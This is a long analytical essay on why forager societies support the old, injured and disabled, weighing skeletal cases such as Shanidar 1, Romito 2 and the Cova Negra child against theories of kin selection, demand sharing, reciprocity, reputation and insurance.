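On this evidence, most people whom foragers would call old are not dependants. A Tsimane couple of 60 normally have more food than they eat, and a Hadza woman of that age may work longer hours than her daughter. When such a person has a fever, the need for help is temporary. Older people and their neighbours can insure each other much as younger people do, and their relatives gain from keeping them alive.

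Frailty at the end of life is a chronic need, and by then the surplus has run out. Gurven's team guessed that old people's other contributions make up for their falling production for perhaps ten years, after which their value to others drops quickly. The team predicted that support for people in their eighties would be rare and that some families would kill them or let them die. This prediction agrees with older reports that the people groups abandoned were mostly decrepit. The team also thought that people produce less than they eat only when they are close to death, in which case others usually have to support them for only a short time.

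The support may also be small compared with what the person once gave. A woman who needs 2,000 calories a day and can do nothing for a year requires 730,000 calories. A Tsimane man of 40 can expect to get about 8.5 million calories from hunting over the rest of his life, although his household eats much of that. Support in the last year or two of life could therefore be repayment for decades of giving.

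The evidence that people are repaid for food they gave earlier is mixed. When Tsimane adults were too ill to get up, their children brought or prepared food in 59% of cases, siblings in 9% and non-relatives in 1%. Parents feed their children more than anyone else, so this pattern is consistent with repayment, but children might also help because they love their parents or live with them. At Arroyo Bandera, however, women over 35 received the least food when they were ill, though many of them must have been giving food away for longer than anyone under 35.

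Even if the debt is real, a self-interested child has no obvious reason to repay it, because, as Fafchamps pointed out, a frail parent has no help left to withhold. Kin selection doesn't explain the support either. It easily explains why grandparents feed grandchildren, but Hamilton's rule counts benefits in survival and fertility, and a dying parent can no longer gain these or help relatives gain them.

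The best selfish reason is the child's own old age, as in Gurven's comparison with a state pension. Suppose that supporting a frail parent costs a person C now, that the same support will be worth B to that person in T years, and that the chance of living that long is s. Giving then pays if

sδᵀB ≥ C.

If the wait is 25 years, the chance of surviving it is one half and the yearly discount factor is 0.95, the support must be worth about seven times as much to the recipient as to the giver. With a discount factor of 0.975, it must be worth about four times as much. Support from a family with enough to eat could well meet that condition, since a meal matters much more to someone who would otherwise starve.

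In the condition, however, B is a result of giving, which is true only if the giver's children will treat him as he treated his parents. A daughter who saw him neglect his father may feel free to neglect him. But feeding him benefits her only if her own children are watching her. Each generation has a reason to support its parents only as long as it expects the next one to enforce the rule.

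## Skeletal evidence of care, up to 2025

Archaeologists cannot ask who brought food to a sick person, as fieldworkers among the Ache could, but the skeletons they study include people with lifelong impairments, who rarely appear in surveys of small villages. The skeletal cases also go back much further. *Caring for people with disability and human growth* notes that the archaeologist Lorna Tilley lists 38, the oldest from 1.77 million years ago and the latest from the 17th century.

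To infer care, a researcher starts with signs of a serious impairment, such as a withered arm. Healing or later wear on the bone shows that the person lived with it for months or years. Finally, the researcher judges that nobody so impaired could have lived that long unaided. Bones are fairly good evidence of the impairment and the survival, but the judgement about help depends on what people had to do to stay alive in that place and how much of it the person could still do.

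### Shanidar 1

The most famous case is a Neanderthal man who lived in what is now Iraq about 50,000 years ago and died at 40 to 50. *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal* (Trinkaus and Villotte, 2017) describes his injuries. A fracture had crushed his left eye socket and probably damaged his sight. His right arm was a weak stump that ended just above the elbow. Injuries and arthritis in his right knee and foot made him walk abnormally, and he probably had a disease that stiffens the back and limbs.

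Trinkaus and Villotte concluded that Shanidar 1 was also effectively deaf in his right ear and probably heard poorly with his left. Bony growths had bridged the opening of the right ear and blocked most of the left. Growths of this kind usually form in ears often exposed to cold water. The researchers relied on a visual examination from the 1970s, without X-rays, so they could not see the inner part of the ear canals.

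Trinkaus and Villotte accept that most of his injuries would not prove care on their own. Wild apes with one eye seem to manage, and apes that have lost a hand or foot in a snare still climb and forage, though less well. They put more weight on his deafness, because a deaf forager on his own would have been easy prey for large carnivores, and on the way the impairments made each other worse.

The argument about carnivores is better evidence that he lived with others than that they fed him. A deaf man in a camp of twenty people benefits from their hearing without any extra effort on their part. With one arm and a limp he could probably still gather some food, but he is very unlikely to have hunted as well as other men. If he ate meat regularly, much of it probably came from their kills. He may also have hunted for twenty years before he was hurt, so his neighbours could have been repaying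 him.

Researchers have had the same argument over a toothless Neanderthal jaw from France. Trinkaus and a colleague thought its owner must have had help to eat. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils*, David DeGusta answered that wild monkeys and apes survive comparable tooth loss and bone disease, though nobody thinks their companions keep them alive. Trinkaus and Villotte replied that DeGusta had considered only the missing teeth and overlooked the infection that had spread through the jaw. An infected jaw suggests the person needed soft food, but it does not necessarily mean somebody else had to find it.

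### Romito 2 and Dettwyler's objection

In 1963 excavators found two people in one grave in Romito cave, in the mountains of southern Italy. The taller one's arm lay around the other, now called Romito 2, who died at 17 to 20. Romito 2 was only about 110 centimetres tall and had very short forearms, hands and feet. Tilley (2015), in *Accommodating difference in the prehistoric past*, recounts the dispute that followed. In 1987 David Frayer and colleagues argued that someone so impaired could have lived that long only with the group's support.

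In *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?*, Dettwyler (1991) rejected this interpretation of Romito 2, Shanidar 1, and a boy with spina bifida from the Windover site in Florida, arguing that it rested on assumptions that neither archaeology nor studies of living peoples justified.

One objection to inferring special care from skeletons was that every camp feeds children for years, so supporting one more person who brings in little food need not be remarkable. Dettwyler objected that archaeologists had treated physical traits as the only measure of productive ability, although someone who cannot hunt may still mind children, make tools or give advice.

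Dettwyler also questioned the assumption that helping a disabled person to survive is always morally right. Hawkes wrote that the Inuit of Labrador regarded killing a suffering parent as an act of devotion. If he was right, compassion could shorten a life, so long survival would be a poor measure of compassion. Dettwyler concluded that skeletons cannot reveal a disabled person's quality of life or the motives of the people around them.

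About ten years later, Frayer withdrew his claim that Romito 2 had received care. Southwell-Wright, Gowland and Powell, in the *Introduction* to *Care in the Past*, write that Dettwyler's paper set the tone for later debate and arguably discouraged research on the subject.

### Tilley's reply

Tilley accepted that archaeologists had been careless, but thought they could make their reasoning about care explicit enough for others to check. She calls her method the bioarchaeology of care, and *Tender hands* sets out its four stages. Her main example is a man from Man Bac in northern Vietnam, who lived in the early Neolithic, about 4,000 years ago.

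1. The researcher describes the skeleton, the grave and the way of life of the time, and tries to diagnose the condition. The vertebrae of the Man Bac man had fused from a disorder present at birth, and his head was permanently turned to the right.
2. Modern medical knowledge then indicates what the condition would have done to the body, and archaeology indicates which daily tasks it would have prevented. If the person probably could not have survived without help, the researcher infers care. The Man Bac man had been paralysed from the waist down since early adolescence and could barely use his upper body, yet he lived for about another ten years or more.
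3. The researcher works out what help the person must have had, for how long, and roughly from how many people. Somebody had to feed this man, wash him and turn him regularly. His skeleton showed no pressure sores or fractures, which suggests that they did it well.
4. The last stage asks what the care implies about the group and the person. Tilley and her colleague Marc Oxenham argued that everyone must have seen that he would never contribute much materially, so the group must have agreed to support him.

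Tilley's doctoral thesis, *Towards a bioarchaeology of care*, added the Index of Care, a computer tool that takes researchers through the stages of analysis.

Her method best answers Dettwyler's doubts about dependence when the impairment is severe. A man who cannot walk and can barely use his arms cannot feed himself, whatever his other abilities. The conclusion that the whole group agreed to support him is weaker, because a mother and a sister could have nursed him while everyone else put up with it. His case is also an imperfect guide to care among mobile foragers, who would have had to carry him from camp to camp.

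Tilley distinguishes direct support, such as feeding and nursing, from accommodation, which means adjusting tasks so that a person can still take part. She thinks Shanidar 1 needed direct support while his injuries were fresh and accommodation afterwards. A person who needs only accommodation still contributes something, so insurance could account for part of the help.

Tilley concluded that Frayer's original interpretation of Romito 2 was correct and that the care took the form of accommodation. This is plausible but hard to refute, since almost any allowance others made would count as accommodation. Tilley also writes that signs of disability exist in bone only because care kept the person alive long enough for them to form. For a case like Romito 2, this assumes that care was given, which is what the researcher has to show.

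### What DNA revealed about Romito 2

Archaeologists had long taken Romito 2 for a male, and Tilley had reasoned that the condition made a male hunter's usual work impossible. Fernandes, Llanos-Lizcano and colleagues (2025), in *A 12,000-Year-Old Case of NPR2-Related Acromesomelic Dysplasia*, extracted DNA from both skeletons and found that they were female, and either mother and daughter or sisters. The University of Vienna's *Ancient DNA reveals 12000 year old case of rare genetic disease* calls mother and daughter more likely. Romito 2 had two altered copies of a gene needed for bone growth. The older woman, about 145 centimetres tall, seems to have had one.

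Romito 2's stiff elbows and short hands would have made it difficult for her to gather, dig and carry. Fernandes and colleagues think she would also have struggled to travel over rough ground. They report that her diet and signs of nutritional stress were similar to those of other people from the cave, and infer that her family group cared for her.

The finding about diet is more direct evidence of how she was fed than her survival is, because a girl who got less food than her neighbours should look worse nourished. But foragers generally produce less than they eat until their late teens, and she died at about that age. Her family had probably given her more help with travel and daily tasks than a healthy girl needs, but perhaps not much more food. The evidence that others would have kept feeding her at 40 is therefore much weaker.

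The DNA also makes kinship a more likely reason for the care, since the older woman was a close relative and the population seems to have been small and somewhat interrelated. It cannot show who fed the younger woman. The people who arranged the grave knew the two women belonged together, but the older woman may not have been the main carer.

### The child from Cova Negra

Adults may have earned help before they were hurt, so some researchers have studied children. In *The child who lived*, Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) examined a fragment of a Neanderthal child's skull from around the right ear. Excavators had collected the fragment, which had lain among animal bones, in a cave near Valencia, Spain, in 1989. The inner ear, which serves hearing and balance, was badly malformed. One of the three balance canals was abnormally wide, and one duct measured 3.4 millimetres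 across, compared with an average of 0.45 millimetres at the same point in six other Neanderthal ears. The team concluded that the child had severe hearing loss and frequent attacks of disabling vertigo.

They then compared the malformations with six syndromes that can cause them. Five did not fit. Pendred syndrome, for example, normally damages a part of the cochlea that was intact in this child. The sixth, Down syndrome, also fitted the unusually small cochlea and central chamber. They estimated that the child had lived past six from the width of a tiny channel in the bone, based on how modern children grow.

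The diagnosis is reasonable but uncertain, because the team had one ear and no DNA, and reached it by elimination. Whether the child was a Neanderthal is also less certain than the title implies. The fossil came from a disturbed, undated layer that also held later tools, so the team had to identify the species from the ear. A statistical comparison of the balance canals gave a 94% probability that the child was a Neanderthal, and the shape of the cochlea also supported this. However, *Bony labyrinth morphology reveals deep population history and isolation among Homo sapiens* describes 13 prehistoric people from northeastern Africa whose ears look more Neanderthal than those of other modern humans, possibly because of abnormal development. The Cova Negra ear falls within this group's range for the canals and the central chamber, so the canals of a malformed ear may be a poor guide to species.

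Conde-Valverde and colleagues argue that the mother could not have given enough care alone while keeping up with a mobile group, so others must have helped. They add that the child had "no possibility to reciprocate", and take the case as support for the view that Neanderthals raised children cooperatively. For comparison, they cite five prehistoric children whom geneticists have identified as having Down syndrome, none of whom lived beyond 16 months.

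But adults in every human group feed small children, who cannot repay them. The child's inability to repay also doesn't rule out reciprocity between adults. If a neighbour carried the child while the mother gathered, the mother could have given the neighbour some of the food that evening.

Kinship would predict the same care. The team compared the child with a wild chimpanzee with Down syndrome that lived for 23 months because its mother cared for it with help from her eldest daughter. When the daughter had an infant of her own and stopped helping, the mother could not manage and the young chimpanzee died. The Cova Negra child may have had a mother, a grandmother and an older sister, and the fossil would look the same whether those three relatives or a whole camp had taken turns caring for the child.

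Kin selection is an imperfect explanation because a child this disabled may have had little chance of having children. But a mother could not have diagnosed the condition at birth, since deafness and poor balance become obvious only over months. By then she would already have been feeding and carrying the child.

How much extra care the Cova Negra child needed depends on the diagnosis. Most babies with Down syndrome have weak muscles and trouble suckling, and they learn to walk late. A child with only malformed ears would have needed much less help. Tilley treats care for the disabled as fundamentally different from raising a healthy infant. *Care of Infants in the Past* objects that her distinction understates how demanding infant care is. The two are very hard to separate in this case, since much of what kept the child alive for six years was the feeding, carrying and watching that every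 child gets.

A child from the Sima de los Huesos, a much older Spanish site, raises a similar difficulty. The child's skull had fused too early and grown out of shape. Trinkaus and Villotte think the child's survival implies more care than ape mothers give, while Conde-Valverde and colleagues think the effect on the brain is too uncertain to tell.

### Broken bones in Patagonia

Single cases cannot show how often people were hurt or helped. In *Bone trauma and interpersonal care among Late Holocene hunter-gatherers from Patagonia, Argentina* (2025), Victoria Romano, Gustavo Flensborg and Alejandro Serna looked for fractures and dislocations in the remains of 189 people. They used the Index of Care to judge how much help each injury would have required.

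*Injuries Suffered by Hunter-Gatherers in Argentina Analyzed* (Archaeology magazine, 2025) reports that about 20% of the 189 people studied had an injury, and that men and women had similar injuries. Most injuries would have needed moderate care that did not disrupt the life of a mobile group. About 18% were limb fractures that probably incapacitated people for three to five months, and about 13% would have needed more than six months of care. One person lived for years after damaging and dislocating a hip. The magazine dates the remains to between 4000 and 250 B.C., but these figures are probably years before the present, since the remains are from the Late Holocene, which covers only about the last 4,000 years.

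If each injured person had one injury, the 13% amounts to about five people, or fewer than 3% of the sample. The true figure may well be higher because the skeletons are incomplete. According to a machine-generated summary of the paper from the scientific publisher JoVE, the material consists of 3,179 pieces of skeleton. That is about 17 per person, and a complete adult skeleton has 206 bones. Most illness also leaves no mark on bone, and few of the infections and bites that kept Shiwiar at home for weeks would have left one.

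According to the same summary, Romano's team concluded that these groups had robust systems of care that kept injured people alive until they recovered. In an earlier study, *A disabling injury reveals interpersonal care among hunter-gatherers in Patagonia*, Romano, Serna and colleagues (2022) described a man with a healed fracture at the top of the shin bone, at the knee. They inferred that others first helped him with basic tasks, then made allowances for him as he became more independent.

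Most of these injuries caused only temporary need, so insurance could explain the help. Insurance less easily explains the help given to the person with the dislocated hip, though others may have hoped at first for a full recovery, and the person may have done useful work afterwards.

### Those who did not survive

The claim that these groups kept their injured alive holds only for people whose bones had time to heal. Suppose one group has 20 crippling accidents and nurses all the victims, while another has 40 and nurses half of them. Both leave 20 healed skeletons, and an archaeologist who finds only those cannot tell the groups apart. The second group's other 20 victims died before their bones could heal, and unhealed breaks can be hard to tell from damage after burial.

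People whom a group abandoned may leave no trace. Holmberg found the remains of the woman the Siriono had left in the forest, but he was there at the time. An archaeologist would be very unlikely to find her, and her bones would probably show no sign of the illness that kept her from walking. If groups buried the people they nursed and left others where they lay, graves will make care look more reliable than it was.

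*From Optimism to Opportunity*, a review of how researchers interpret skeletons, explains that the frailest people of any age are the most likely to die and so to enter the sample. Children with severe impairments may therefore be more common among a group's buried children than among its living ones. Nobody knows how far this offsets the missing bodies of people who were abandoned.

Because of these gaps, skeletons are better evidence that long-term care sometimes happened than of how often it did. The Man Bac man shows that some prehistoric people supported someone who could not repay them. Even a hundred similar cases would not show that such support was usual, because we would still not know how many people in his condition were left to die.

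The reasons for care leave even less trace. Shanidar 1's bones would look the same whether his companions fed him because he was their brother, because he had once fed them, because the camp thought well of generous hunters, or because they pitied him.

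## Why groups feed people who can never repay: explanations up to 2026

Researchers cannot tell from bones why Shanidar 1's companions helped him, but they can watch living people give food and see whom they favour. Insurance explains little or none of the food given to someone who will never produce any. Anthropologists and biologists have proposed other explanations, including kinship and fear of gossip. They devised most of these to explain sharing in general, so they have to extend each one somewhat to cover an adult with a lasting disability.

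### Relatives who repay and relatives who cannot

Kin selection could explain some of this support, because Hamilton's rule doesn't require the recipient to return anything. The rule counts only gains in survival and births. A disabled woman who can have children, or look after her brother's, may gain a good deal from food by that measure. The rule doesn't favor giving even a small amount of food to someone who can do neither, such as a dying parent or some disabled adults.

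Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill (2008), in *Reciprocal altruism, rather than kin selection, maintains nepotistic food transfers*, tested whether relatives give as the rule requires. They watched each of the 23 Ache households at Arroyo Bandera for 51 to 60 hours in 1998 and counted the calories that passed in each direction between all 253 pairs. They measured kinship as the average relatedness between the members of two households, so the households of two brothers with unrelated wives scored 0.125. They measured need by comparing what a household produced with what its members required at their ages.

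If kin selection maintains these gifts, the needier of two related households should receive more than it gives, and the difference should be larger between closer kin. Unrelated households should not show this pattern.

| Kinship between households | Pairs | Extra calories in the smaller flow per extra calorie in the larger | Extra net calories to the needier household per unit of need |
|---|---|---|---|
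| Close | 34 | 0.56 | 3,484 |
| Near | 34 | 0.15 | 4,262 |
| Distant | 33 | 0.04 | 2,351 |
| None | 152 | 0.09 | 2,527 |

One unit of need is the gap between a household that produces the average amount and one of the same size that produces nothing. The last column shows that food flowed towards the needier household regardless of kinship. The flow increased somewhat more steeply with need among close and near kin, as Hamilton's rule predicts, but the difference could well have been due to chance.

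The third column shows that close kin repaid each other much more fully than others did. Allen-Arave and colleagues concluded that the Ache prefer relatives as exchange partners because relatives live nearby, know each other well and are less likely to cheat. They compared Hamilton's rule, rB > C, with the rule for exchange, pB > C, where p is the chance that the two will deal with each other again. Under Hamilton's rule, a gift to a sibling must benefit the sibling more than twice as much as the giver loses, but under the rule for exchange, a benefit just over 1.1 times the loss is enough if the siblings are 90% likely to deal with each other again.

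They also pointed out that the overall match between giving and receiving fell from 0.21 to 0.19 when they held kinship constant, and took this as a sign that relatives repay each other more strictly. This is weak evidence because relatives give each other more food in both directions, so removing the effect of kinship would lower the match even if relatives did not keep track of what they owed each other. The slopes in the table are better evidence, though habits of eating together could also produce them.

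If relatives receive more mainly because they give more, kinship does little for a disabled cousin who has nothing to give. But Allen-Arave and colleagues expected kin selection to matter most where repayment is unlikely and the recipient gains far more from the food than the giver loses, which describes feeding a disabled relative fairly well. They could not test this with their data, because members of an Ache household eat from a common plate and a giver cannot choose which of them gets the food.

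The flow of food to needier households also does not show that the Ache support people in chronic need. A household counted as needy if it produced little or had many mouths to feed, so some were probably young families whose shortage was temporary. The count also left out any repayment in work or tools.

In *Social Structure Facilitated the Evolution of Care-giving*, Kessler, Bonnell and colleagues (2018) studied kin selection by simulating communities of 50 to 200 early humans and introducing one disease after another. Carers could give a patient food, water, help with hygiene or protection, and each kind of care slowed the infection but exposed the carer to it. The team compared four societies. In the first, only mothers cared for their offspring. The second added care by fathers and between partners, and the third also gave each person a randomly chosen helper. In the fourth, relatives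 as distant as cousins helped.

When care was not very effective, as was presumably the case at first, selection favoured it only in small communities where a wide circle of kin gave it. In those communities, the disease spread no further than it did where only mothers gave care. Everywhere else, carers spread infection, and selection worked against the mental abilities that caring requires.

Relatives in this simulation stop giving care when the cost exceeds the benefit. The team measured both by features of the disease, such as how infectious the patient is and how likely they are to recover. Patients either die or get well. The model adds a reason to care for someone who will never repay, because a patient who recovers sooner infects fewer of the carer's relatives. That reason doesn't apply to someone with a noninfectious condition, such as a broken back.

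### Asking for a share

Hadza who walk up to a carcass and ask "Where's mine?" offer nothing in return. In 1993 Nicolas Peterson, who worked with Aboriginal Australians, named this behaviour demand sharing. He argued that foragers give much of their food because someone asks for it, and that this saves the owner from working out who deserves a share most. James Woodburn, who had lived among the Hadza, argued in 1998 that their meat sharing is not a form of exchange. He compared it to taxation, in which people are obliged to pay and those who benefit owe them nothing.

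If they are right, a person who will never produce anything has as good a claim to food as a hunter, because the claim does not depend on past or future gifts. Among the Ik, according to Anthropology News, a hungry person who finds a neighbour eating may take some of the meal without asking.

The Agta of the Philippines provide the clearest evidence that people can obtain food through demands instead of repayment. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* combines records of food sharing with two experimental games played in several camps. People in stable camps gave more to those who gave to them. Where membership kept changing, people still got food from others, but by taking or demanding it. Demand sharing therefore works in camps where neighbours are unlikely to stay long enough to repay, which is where insurance fails.

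Demands do not explain all generosity. Allen-Arave and colleagues doubted that demands drove sharing at Arroyo Bandera, because Ache families harvested and carried home more food than they needed and then gave most of it to the same few households. People who shared only under pressure would have left the extra food in the field for others to fetch.

Demand sharing works less well for disabled people because a demand has little force when refusing it brings no trouble. A healthy hunter who is turned away may later keep his own meat or start a fight. Turning away a paralysed man brings no such trouble unless other people take his side. The complaints of old Ju/'hoansi people worked because neighbours could hear them and might think badly of the old people's children. A person who can't speak, or whose family has moved on, can't apply this pressure. An owner who expects demands can also hide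 his food.

### Gifts between partners

Some peoples have formal partnerships in which being in need entitles a partner to receive help. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Athena Aktipis defines need-based transfers as those that depend on the recipient's need and usually on the giver's ability to give. Vampire bats appear to follow a similar rule, since those in the worst condition are the most likely to get blood from others.

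The best-studied human case is *osotua*, a custom of the Maasai, who herd cattle in East Africa. The word means "umbilical cord". Partners help each other when one loses animals to drought, disease or theft. The Maasai distinguish these gifts from debts, which they call *esile*. According to Anthropology News, interviews and experimental games suggested that the custom's practical purpose is to keep a partner able to help in turn.

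An example shows how ignoring debts can benefit the giver. Suppose a family needs 60 cattle to live. One partner has 100, and the other has 60 and loses 20 in each of two successive years. If the richer partner gives 20 each time, both families end with 60 cattle. If he keeps accounts and refuses a second gift until the first is repaid, he ends with 80 cattle, while his partner drops to 40 and has to give up herding. The richer man then has more cattle but nobody to ask for help in the next drought. In simulations of this kind published in 2016, Aktipis, Lee Cronk and colleagues found that herds lasted longer when partners gave according to need than when they kept accounts.

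*In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* extends the simulations to larger partnerships and to partners who break the rules. Refusing to help always harmed the person who refused in the long term, and the harm grew with the size of the partnership. Asking for help without needing it did little or no harm. This suggests that partners have no strong reason to investigate each request, which helps anyone whose need is hard to prove.

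However, the greedy partner in such a simulation can still give when someone else is in trouble. A self-interested herder gains nothing by keeping alive a partner who can never give, so refusing him does the herder no harm. Osotua also covers losses that nobody could have foreseen, whereas a crippling injury, though itself unpredictable, creates a need that is predictable every year afterwards.

The Ju/'hoansi maintain long-distance partnerships by giving gifts of little economic value, a system they call *hxaro*. When food or water runs short, they can ask these partners for help. Someone who cannot hunt might keep such partners, since the gifts are worth little, but he would have to reach them or find somebody willing to carry him or his request.

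*A friend in need is a friend indeed* (Smith, Dyble and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the Agta that tested need against assortment as explanations for sharing. Some recent models explain cooperation between unrelated people by assortment, in which generous people seek each other out and leave the stingy to each other. Someone with nothing to give would fare very badly under assortment. In the experiment, need predicted who received resources, and cooperative people did not favour one another in the way those models require.

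*Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling* describes one Agta game of this type, played with 290 adults in 18 camps. Each player looked in private at photographs of himself or herself and up to ten camp-mates, and decided who should get portions of rice. Nobody in camp could pressure the player, so demands do not easily explain giving to the needy under these conditions.

Rice in a game probably stands in reasonably well for real food, because Agta in the camp-stability research shared rice in much the same way as other food. The greater weakness is that giving a poor neighbour rice once shows sympathy, but not a willingness to feed that neighbour every day for ten years.

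### Giving in front of others

A gift may also pay because other people see it. The reward then comes from third parties, so it makes no difference whether the recipient can repay. Suppose that a gift costs c, that m people hear about it, and that each of them becomes willing, with probability g, to do the giver a favour worth b. The gift pays if

mgb > c.

If ten people hear of a gift and one in five returns a favour, the giver breaks even when each favour is worth half of what they gave up. Feeding a helpless person may be a better advertisement than feeding a successful hunter, because onlookers can rule out that the giver hopes to get meat back.

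The argument depends on how onlookers judge people who never give. If they think well of givers and badly of everyone else, they will judge a disabled man who cannot give as harshly as a healthy man who refuses to, and feeding the disabled man may win no praise. Onlookers must also excuse people who are unable to give. The Ache at Arroyo Bandera seem to have judged each other by the share of their food they gave away. This standard is fair to people who produce little, but it cannot be applied to someone who produces nothing.

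There is decent evidence that being watched makes people more generous. Allen-Arave and colleagues cite economic experiments in which Ache players contributed more in public, where bystanders urged them to cooperate, than in private. Generous Ache also received more food when they fell ill, which is the kind of reward the argument depends on.

Many Ik believe that earth spirits called *kijawika* watch how people behave, reward the generous and punish the selfish. When researchers gave Ik money and let them pass some of it to an anonymous stranger, they were about as generous as people elsewhere. When the researchers told them that the recipient was needy and reminded them of the spirits, their generosity rose far above the usual level. Anthropology News reports the two changes together, so the rise could be due to sympathy, the thought of being watched, or both.

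Records of who gives to whom cannot settle why groups feed people who can never repay. Among the Sama, a seafaring people of the Philippines, a household receives almost as much from others on an average day as it earns. *Inter-household transfers of material goods among Sama “sea nomads” of the Philippines* explains that a flow from rich households to poor ones is consistent with both economic assistance and rich families showing off their wealth. A better test would compare what the same family gives a helpless neighbour in public with what it gives when nobody is likely to find out.

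Long-term care also does little to advertise a giver's generosity. Most of it happens inside a house, at night or behind a screen of leaves, and people stop noticing routine meals. A family that wanted only praise could bring the disabled neighbour a large piece of meat once a month. Stopping would attract attention, though, so reputation may do more to keep care going than to start it. Even then, a giver who stops saves a day's care, c, today and on every later day, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). With a daily discount factor δ of 0.99, the damage to his reputation would have to be worth a hundred days of care to keep him giving.

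### A rule adopted before anyone knows

Like the two partners De Weerdt and Fafchamps described, the healthy members of a group all have a selfish reason to want a rule that supports disabled people, since any of them might need it. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of lasting disability, an able person eats 1 unit of food, and a disabled person without support gets 0.1 from scraps. If the rule gives each disabled person half a unit, each able person gives up 0.02 × 0.5/0.98 units, or about 1% of their food.

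With the same logarithmic utility as for the two foragers, a person's expected utility is −0.046 without the rule and −0.024 with it, so everybody prefers the rule. At this stage, care for the permanently helpless is insurance with a premium of 1%.

Afterwards, an able person who knows he will stay able would rather drop the rule, because he gives up 1% of his food and gets nothing in return. But few foragers can be that sure. In this example, someone whose remaining chance of disability is about one in 160 still gains from keeping the rule, provided that those who stop giving also lose their protection. A hunter who climbs trees for honey can hardly assume his risk is lower than that.

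The rule is harder to keep when several adults in a small camp become disabled. If three of twelve do, the other nine must each give up a sixth of their food instead of a hundredth. Adults who keep such a rule also already know that they were not born disabled, so it cannot insure them against that, but they might want to insure against having a disabled child whom they could not support alone or who outlived them.

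A rule of feeding everyone also means the camp doesn't have to judge who will recover. Suppose four out of five adults who still cannot work after a month will recover, and nobody can tell which four. The fifth lives another three years and eats 1,095 days' worth of food. Ignoring what the other four eat while they recover, the camp gets back at least as much food as it gives if each of them later gives others at least 274 days' worth. A Tsimane man of 40 can expect to bring in many times that by hunting, though not all of it would go to others.

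Sugiyama's Shiwiar cases suggest that deciding whom to feed by how long they had been ill would have been a serious mistake, since most of the people he questioned had survived a month or so of disability. But uncertainty about recovery is a good reason to feed someone only while it lasts. After two years, everybody knows that a man with no feeling in his legs will not hunt again. If a camp kept feeding him, it would have to be because its members disliked making exceptions or feared what exceptions might lead to.

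People who are well off enough to feel safe may have less reason to stay in such arrangements. Anthropology News reports that Maasai households that depend less on their herds put less effort into helping restock other people's herds and exchange fewer gifts. A wealthy family can absorb its own losses, so it gains less from the common protection, and it also faces more requests for help.

Page, Migliano and colleagues (2023), in *Sedentarization and maternal childcare networks*, looked for the same change in childcare among the Agta. They expected mothers in mobile camps, where people own little, to rely on a wide circle that included unrelated people, and mothers in settled camps, where families can store rice, to rely on close kin. They followed 78 small children, only 18 of them in mobile camps, for nine hours each. Grandmothers and sisters provided more care in settled camps, but male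 relatives provided less, and the team concluded that the results offered little support for the theory. Girls worked harder in settled camps, and grandmothers had fewer dependent children of their own, which may explain the pattern even if families had not withdrawn from insurance.

If groups adopt rules by convention, two groups in similar conditions may follow quite different rules. In *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, Ahedo, Caro and colleagues (2019) compared 18 societies in the Americas with four in Siberia and found that ecology, geography and ways of getting food could not by themselves explain the differences in how these societies shared. This fits the theory of repeated games, in which many customs can be stable in the same environment.

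The comparison is less conclusive than it sounds because the dates often do not match. For the Iñupiat of Barrow, Alaska, for example, the recorded sharing practices come from 1970 to 2000, while the environmental and economic data are for 1880. Such gaps would hide a real connection between custom and livelihood. Ahedo's team also studied how people divide food, from the hunt to the meal, but not whether a society fed those who could not work.

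### Attachment, pity and the fear of talk

A mother feeds her child because she loves it, without calculating whether she will benefit. Selection could favour such feelings because they led to useful help often enough, even if they also led people to give help that brought no benefit. On this view, people feed a permanently helpless relative or friend for the same reasons that they feed a temporarily helpless one, because the feeling is a response to suffering and familiarity, whether or not the person will recover.

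*Could care giving have altered the evolution of human immune strategies?* (Gilbert and Kessler, 2024) reviews reports of lions, foxes and mongooses bringing food to companions who can't hunt, and of elephants and giraffes staying near companions who can't keep up. Within a species, such help often takes the same form as care for the young, so several researchers have suggested that care for the sick grew out of care for offspring. Such help is also more common in species whose members help raise each other's young, as humans do.

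Gilbert and Kessler's simulation provides a possible mechanism for this idea. In it, early humans gave part of their food to infected relatives over about 50 generations. Care improved children's survival by helping them develop lasting immunity, which takes a lot of energy to build. A readiness to look after sick relatives could therefore have spread because it saved children, and would then also have benefited adults whose care brought no such gain. The simulation does not include adults with lasting disabilities, so this last step is conjecture.

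Attachment easily explains cases such as the Cova Negra child, whose relatives would already have been feeding and carrying it when its deafness became obvious. It also fits the Tanzanian village where households with a disabled member received more gifts, especially from relatives. It predicts that a disabled stranger would get much less help than a disabled brother, even if both had equally little to offer.

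This explanation can be made to fit any kindness after the event. People who abandon a lame aunt presumably have the same capacity for love as people who carry her, and the Ache who killed orphans were devoted to their own children. The explanation is useful only if it specifies beforehand which signs arouse the feeling and what overrides it. Hunger is one thing that overrides it. Turnbull visited the Ik during a severe drought and famine, when hunting grounds they had used were closed to them, and Anthropology News attributes much of the selfishness he saw to starvation.

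An experiment at the University of Minnesota during the Second World War supports that interpretation. Thirty-six volunteers lost more than a quarter of their body weight in six months of semi-starvation, and became irritable, withdrawn and obsessed with food. The anthropologist Robert Dirks found a similar pattern in records of famines around the world. Sharing may increase at first, when people are alarmed, but they then withdraw and concentrate on finding food. A person who depends entirely on others would be in most danger at that later stage, even if his relatives love him.

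Feelings vary between people, so a group that relied on them alone would let the dependants of cold-hearted families starve. Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that foragers act together against people who bully others or keep too much for themselves. They begin with criticism and ridicule, and may go on to shunning, expulsion and occasionally killing. The same pressure can make a reluctant nephew feed his blind uncle. Gossip demands very little of each speaker, which partly explains why anyone would bother to punish him.

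Children seem to learn how generous to be from the people around them. *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children* reports a game in which 179 children aged 3 to 18 each received five sweets and chose whether to keep each one or give it to somebody. Children shared more in camps where the adults shared more, and this was the only strong predictor. How much their own parents shared made little difference, which suggests that children follow the customs of the camp rather than inherit kindness. But children and adults in the same camp also live under the same conditions, so the amount of food available may explain part of the similarity.

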